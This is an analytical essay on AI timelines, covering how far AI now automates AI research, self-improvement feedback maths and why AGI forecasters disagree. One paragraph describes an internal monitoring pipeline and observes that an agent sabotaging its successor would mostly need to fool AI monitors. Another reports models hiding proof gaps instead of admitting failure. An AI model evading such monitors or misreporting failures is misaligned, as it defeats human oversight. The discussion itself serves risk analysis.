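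IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The results are therefore self-reported and graded by the company's own model. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which could make later figures more reliable.

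Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If all tasks took equally long, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, making research only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

The same disclosure matters for the risk of sabotage. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. An agent that tried to plant a flaw in its successor would therefore mostly have to fool other AIs rather than people.

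METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

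OpenAI and Google have made similar claims with less detail. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

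In a Financial Times interview covered by Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Koray Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the recent leap in Google's Gemini models. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) adds that AI agents control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run their own experiments, but that no automatic process yet produces the next model. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview didn't disclose the size of the improvement. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu also gave much of the credit to investments made six or seven months earlier. His remarks show that Google uses AI agents for real research, but give little indication of how much the agents contribute.

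Models do best at research when a clear score tells them whether they are improving. Tom's Hardware describes METR's older RE-Bench tests, in which the best agents beat human experts who had two hours, but people pulled ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high at 32. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours on optimisation problems, though they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the copies scored 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers, at a cost of about $18,000.

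Agents did worse in an outside test of more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents couldn't have found the answers in their training data. Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions is more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Judgement may be improving, but this evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

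Estimates of how much AI helps technical workers differ widely. Most of these figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, and two come from the February interview.

| Measure | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced programmers working on familiar software, 2025 | About 20% less productive with AI | An outside study that compared actual output |
| Overall speed-up from coding models, early 2026 | 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier | Amodei's guess |
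| Productivity of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as high | The workers' own estimates, collected by METR |
| Productivity of Anthropic's researchers, 2026 | About 4 times as high | The researchers' own estimates |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as much | Anthropic's records |

The programmers in the 2025 study felt more productive even though they got less done, a good reason to distrust the workers' own estimates. The increase in code is easier to measure but may exaggerate the benefit, because people still have to review what the models write. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

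### Could the research keep accelerating by itself?

Better algorithms lead to more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any additional people or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

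The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Judging from past models, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, so the last factor is 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

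The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain was about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The product is then about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to only another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on toward zero. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase.

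This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The 9% gain is also an average, so recent gains could be larger. If almost all of a fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak but appears to be strengthening.

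Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to the cheaper process can save at most another $500,000. Experiments that need more chips, or research decisions that models make badly, could become this kind of bottleneck.

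The indirect route could still lead to an AGI-level threat if research accelerates only for a while. If the missing abilities are a few discoveries away, doubling the speed of research could halve the time needed to find them. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AIs will first accelerate progress on narrow, easily tested problems and remain less effective at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also suggest that a narrow system trying to improve its test scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights during use. A company could then acquire continual learning without having set out to build it.

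## How long will it take, and why do forecasters disagree?

If an AGI-level threat requires continual learning or general reinforcement learning, its timing depends on when those abilities arrive. Published dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Sources include people inside AI companies, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), and Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Ruthenis (2025) argues in *A Bear Case* that no known way of improving language models leads to AGI. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025) is a written debate in which Abram Demski expects AGI soon and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doesn't.

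| Who | Stated | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | None |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 | None |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Another five to ten years | None |
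| A co-author of *AI 2027* | June 2025 | The same event as Patel's for 2032 | 50% by the end of 2028 | AI speeds up AI research first |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | "Things going crazy" | 50% by about 2032 | None |
| Nesov | Around the end of 2025 | AGI | Continual learning doesn't bring it into 2026–2028; new methods become affordable from 2029–2031 | AIs don't apply RLVR to themselves |
| Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher | In an interview with Patel | AGI | About a decade away | None |
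| Demski | July 2025 | AI that is better than people at almost everything | About 50% by 2029, or 60% by 2030 | None |
| Benson-Tilsen | July 2025 | AGI from the current work of AI companies | Under 4% by 2030 | None |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | A different approach that reaches AGI | Roughly 5 to 15 years, probably in the 2030s | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |
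| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 | None |

### Few of these dates answer the same question

Only Patel and the forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, put dates on the same event, so the gap between their dates reflects a real disagreement. They agree about much else. The co-author expects AI to program better than any person by early 2028, and thinks this is about as hard as doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. Patel gives even odds that AI will be able to do those taxes by 2028.

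Amodei and the Forecasting Research Institute are forecasting similar events: AI that can do nearly all work that doesn't need a body. Amodei gives this roughly even odds by early 2029. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. This implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although multiplying two medians is a rough method. Small differences in definition can't explain a gap of two decades. The Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

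In other cases the definition matters a lot. Forecasters on Metaculus expect "weakly general AI" four years before the "first general AI system". Benson-Tilsen's 4% covers only AGI that grows out of what the companies are doing now, while Demski's 60% would also include AGI from a breakthrough in a university. The two forecasters still disagree widely, but by less than the gap between 4% and 60%.

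None of these forecasts is directly about an AGI-level threat. Ruthenis's comes closest, since he expects that by default everyone will die less than a year after someone finds the new approach.

### Forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfactory way in 2026. As of December, the public evidence is against him, since no large developer appears to sell a general assistant that updates its own weights for each customer. But "satisfactory" is vague, and a user may be satisfied with an assistant that keeps notes on her preferences. A company could also have a better method that it hasn't released.

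Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken also forecast in 2025 that reliable computer-use agents would exist by the end of 2026. As Patel describes it, a user could tell such an agent to do her taxes, and it would search her email, request missing invoices, ask her about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel bet against this. He pointed out that developers have to wait through hours of an agent's work before they can tell whether an attempt succeeded, and that there is no large body of recorded computer use to train on. It is hard to say who won, because a convincing demonstration doesn't prove that an agent can do the whole job reliably, and standard tests cover only parts of the job.

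Patel predicted in a December 2025 essay that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress but far from human level. The second part of that prediction describes Cursor's Composer well, though Cursor is smaller than the companies he had in mind.

Composer also shows that correctly predicting when a method will arrive can tell a forecaster little about when a model will master a job. Its five-hour update cycle in March 2026 came about a year before the date *AI 2027* gives for weekly updates, but the updates brought only small gains.

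Ruthenis made the most detailed sceptical predictions. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in particular environments and useless outside them. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games counts against this, although it needed a harness with special context management. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. They took longer on the hardest tier, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Epoch AI declared that tier saturated in September 2026, after Astra scored 97.6%.

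Ruthenis thought longer reasoning probably wouldn't solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean.

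This is only one theorem, and a person worked on it with the model. Proofs can also be checked automatically, which suits RLVR. But if the report is right, the result comes close enough to Ruthenis's exception that his 2025 essay is now weak evidence about what language models can't do. His date for a new approach could still be right, since it depends on how many abilities are still missing and how hard they are to find.

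### How much depends on needing a breakthrough

Suppose q is the probability that AGI requires a breakthrough. Let a be the chance of AGI by 2030 if it doesn't, and b the chance if it does. The overall chance by 2030 is then

P = (1 − q) × a + q × b

In an invented example, two forecasters agree that a, the probability if no breakthrough is needed, is 60% and that b, the probability if one is needed, is 15%. One thinks there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough is needed and gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%. The other puts that chance at 80% and gets 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%. Their forecasts would differ by 27 percentage points even if they agreed about every chip, test and company.

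The gap between their forecasts equals the difference in q multiplied by (a − b), or 0.6 × 45 = 27 points. They could close it by settling whether a breakthrough is necessary, which is hard. The gap would also shrink if they came to believe that a breakthrough wouldn't take long, because b would then be closer to a.

### Is anything missing that more training won't supply?

Demski thinks a breakthrough is unlikely to be needed, because developers have already twice raised the limit on what language models can do. A model that only predicts text can't do much better than the people who wrote the text. Training on human preferences raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written it. RLVR raised it again, to whatever a program can check. He thinks further changes could let models work out everything that follows from existing human knowledge, which he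 considers dangerous in itself.

Demski concedes that the models he used in mid-2025 struggled with new ideas. They could teach him category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly different from a textbook exercise. When he asked for a new proof, they often hid the gap by assuming what they had to prove. He suspected that training had taught them to satisfy the request instead of reporting failure, which a developer could correct. He also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much text as a person encounters and reached the level of GPT-2. Language models may therefore use so much data partly because companies had plenty of text and little reason to use less.

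Benson-Tilsen isn't impressed by a result at the level of GPT-2. He argues that a strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an immense search, and that nobody has shown AI companies have most of them. When models began to do impressive things, people concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent, but he thinks they should also have concluded that those things required less intelligence than they had believed.

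He also doesn't expect models to pick up the missing ideas from text. Mathematicians publish a proof but leave out the false starts, the half-formed combinations and the small judgements about what to drop. A model trained on finished proofs therefore gets little practice at discovery. This objection is strong against pretraining but weaker against reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own false starts and is rewarded when an attempt works. The mathematical results of late 2026 support Demski's view on this point, at least in fields where a program can check the answer.

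A participant at an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen offered a different reason for doubt. Demski could suggest a remedy for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but the participant thought there would be further weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that developers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that they don't have to fix every weakness themselves if they first fix enough of them for AIs to take over the research.

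The answer is sound but incomplete, because repeated attempts take time, so a long list of hidden weaknesses still means a later date. Continual learning may be an example. Researchers have known about some of its obstacles, such as forgetting, for decades, but the problem of deciding what is worth learning becomes obvious only when a developer tries to leave a model in a job for months.

### Alexander's case that a breakthrough costs little time

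In the Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this puts AGI far in the future. He starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

One way to make the rule precise is to assume that the present is equally likely to be at any point in the interval between two breakthroughs. If the last one was t years ago, the chance of waiting more than s further years is

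P(wait > s) = t / (t + s)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so the median wait for something equally important is another nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9 + 3) = 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the next such breakthrough comes within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for a breakthrough of that size is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes about five years or less. He remarks that people who expect AGI from language models alone think it will arrive about that soon.

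He thinks these waits are, if anything, too long, because far more people now work on AI and AIs have started to help them. He also expects little delay between a discovery and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building larger models. The chips and data centres now exist, so a company that believed in a new method could train it at the scale of a human brain almost immediately.

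In the formula for the two forecasters, this argument raises b. Over the four years from 2026 to 2030, Lindy's Law gives 4/13, or 31%, for a breakthrough the size of the transformer. With 31% in place of the invented 15%, the forecasters arrive at 54% and 37%, and the gap between them shrinks from 27 points to 17. (This treats the breakthrough as if AGI followed at once.)

The formula also allows for long waits. It gives a 25% chance that the next breakthrough as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one as big as deep learning takes more than 48. It can also be badly wrong. Alexander lists nothing comparable between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and the next breakthrough in 2010. A forecaster who applied the formula in 2009 would have put the median for that breakthrough at 2051.

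A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when someone will make a discovery as important as the transformer, which may not be the discovery AGI needs. The next great advance might make models ten times cheaper without making them better at learning on the job. If AGI needs two breakthroughs that researchers can pursue at the same time, and each has an independent 31% chance by 2030, the chance of both is about 9%. If it needs three, the chance is 3%. The whack-a-mole argument therefore weakens Alexander's case more than Demski's.

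Benson-Tilsen would dispute the speed as well. He says most researchers never have the kind of idea that's needed, a lucky one has one, and only a rare genius has several. Giving people ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many of these ideas. He also believes the big AI companies are working on the wrong problem, so their speed doesn't matter.

His case for a late date is largely that people who don't know which ideas are missing should spread their probability over many years. But Lindy's Law is also a way to express that ignorance, and it puts quite a lot of probability on the next few years. To get that probability under 4%, he also needs his claim that the companies are looking in the wrong place. That claim was easier to defend in mid-2025, before test-time training, self-distillation and the other methods aimed directly at continual learning were published.

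### How long has it taken to close a known gap?

Patel is less sceptical than Benson-Tilsen, but he thinks even simple ideas take a long time to get working. Training a model on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers looks obvious in retrospect, but by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first model trained this way. He expects computer use to take longer, and compares the agents of 2025 with GPT-2, which came four years before GPT-4. He allows seven years for learning on the job, and notes that seven years earlier GPT-1 had just come out.

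A co-author of *AI 2027* thinks automated research could produce in 2028 an invention that would otherwise arrive in 2032. If AIs that program better than anyone appear in early 2028, research would have to average at least four times its ordinary speed from then on to fit four years of progress into that year.

Anthropic's researchers reported about that much of a speed-up in their own productivity in 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Productivity gains also don't speed up discovery by the same amount, because experiments take time however quickly someone writes the code. The forecast for 2028 is therefore possible, but it needs a large acceleration to happen on schedule. If the acceleration comes two years late, most of the disagreement with Patel disappears.

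### What a trend line assumes about missing abilities

Many short forecasts rely on extending a trend, so they contain no explicit estimate of when anyone will solve continual learning. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model software and research tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours is

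p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls with length. The horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour ones.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. Progress has been faster recently, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

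The graduate's six months at the pump firm come to about 1,000 working hours. Getting from 16 hours to 1,000 takes six doublings. A model would reach that length in March 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in the middle of 2029 if each takes 196 days.

This calculation treats six months of work as different from two days of work only in length. But someone can finish a two-day task with what she already knows and a page of instructions, whereas the graduate spent much of her six months learning how to do the job. Ruthenis similarly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistically clean, while real work is often difficult because it is messy.

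A missing ability could leave almost no trace in the trend until it stopped it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's lack of skill alone would limit it to 16 hours, and its inability to learn would limit it to 200. If both cause failures independently and at constant rates, the combined horizon satisfies

1/h = 1/16 + 1/200

which gives 14.8 hours. Nobody would notice so small a shortfall in a noisy test. Now suppose better training raises the limit from skill to 1,000 hours while the limit from learning stays at 200. The combined horizon is 167 hours, and a forecaster who had extended the trend to 1,000 would be wrong by a factor of six.

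Extending the trend is reasonable if the limit from learning also rises, which it may well do because developers keep improving context management, notes and training on records of use. Some inventions that nobody can yet describe are also reasonable to expect, since the past trend already includes several, such as RLVR. Alexander takes this argument furthest in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks AI companies have little reason to risk money on new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had, before progress resumed where it left off.

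That may be true of obstacles that already have a proposed solution. Continual learning partly fits, since researchers have published many methods, most of which companies haven't yet tried at full scale. But the essay gives no evidence that any of them will work, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that one will. The trend is more reliable for the next doubling or two than for the next six, and more reliable for programming than for running a company.

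### Gradual progress or a single discovery

Patel expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning long before anyone has one that works like a person's, because competition pushes them to ship whatever they have. Ruthenis expects a discovery, which might be a slight change to language models or something completely new, and might come from a large company or an unknown one.

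A commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggested that small improvements to language models might add up to AGI. Ruthenis answered that human technology doesn't advance this way, since nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages or the atomic bomb by adjusting TNT.

A critic responded that most technologies improve through many small steps. In one public contest, 21 improvements cut the time needed to train a small language model by a factor of 15, an average of about 14% each (1.14²¹ ≈ 15). Even the transformer, the usual example of a sudden breakthrough, less than doubled the rate at which language models' prediction errors were falling. The critic estimated that Ruthenis's scenario would need a change about four times as large.

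The aeroplane and the atomic bomb show that sudden advances happen, but the critic's figures are about AI itself, so they are better evidence of how it usually progresses. They would be weaker evidence about the kind of system Byrnes imagines, which wouldn't be a language model.

A gradual advance would also be harder to date. Two forecasters who expected the same progress each year might still choose different years for the arrival of continual learning, because one would count an assistant that learns a firm's routines and the other would wait for one that learns as fast as a person.

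### Why the odds fall after 2030

Patel and Demski both expect the yearly chance of AGI arriving to fall if it hasn't arrived by about 2030. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, mostly because companies spent more money, and spending can't keep growing that fast for long. At fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. If growth fell to 1.4-fold a year (an invented figure), the same increase would take almost 14 years.

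A participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's essay estimated that training a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation would take about three million chips of a generation expected around 2030. By that estimate, the system would cost about $300 billion to build and draw 12 gigawatts. At the same prices, ten times as much computation would cost $3 trillion.

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, that would also be evidence that something was missing. The forecaster who began with a 20% probability that AGI needs a breakthrough gave it a 49% chance of not arriving by 2030. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, her probability that it needs a breakthrough would rise to (0.2 × 0.85) / 0.49, or about 35%. This would give her a second reason to lower her forecast for the following years.

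Nesov's dates also depend on computing power. He thinks that from 2029 to 2031 companies will have enough to try expensive methods such as reinforcement learning on ordinary text. Income from assistants that learn on the job could secure funding for training systems of more than five gigawatts by 2028 to 2030. So although he doesn't expect continual learning to lead to AGI before 2029, it might help companies afford the later methods sooner.

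Cheaper computing could also make missing ideas easier to find. A participant in the discussion of Demski and Benson-Tilsen's debate expected researchers in the 2030s to be able to run many experiments at the scale of a human brain, which only a few companies can afford today. More attempts elsewhere might then partly offset slower growth at the largest companies, so the odds would fall less steeply than Patel and Demski expect.

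### A late date can go with more alarm

Forecasters who agreed on a date for continual learning could still disagree about what would happen next. Patel thinks a system that learned on the job might quickly become a superintelligence, because copies doing every kind of work could combine what they learned. Greenblatt replies that this could take longer if efficient learning required a lot of computing power. Nesov doubts that the shallow kind of learning would add much danger.

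This can give the forecaster who expects AGI later more reason to worry. In another invented example, the forecaster who gives AGI a 51% chance by 2030 thinks it would come in stages that people could manage, and puts the chance that it then becomes an AGI-level threat at 10%. The one who gives it 24% expects a sudden discovery in an unprepared world and puts that chance at 50%. The second forecaster then sees a 12% risk from AGI that arrives by 2030, and the first sees about 5%. Ruthenis's view is similar to the second forecaster's. He thinks existing language models will remain tools, but expects their successor to kill everyone within a year.
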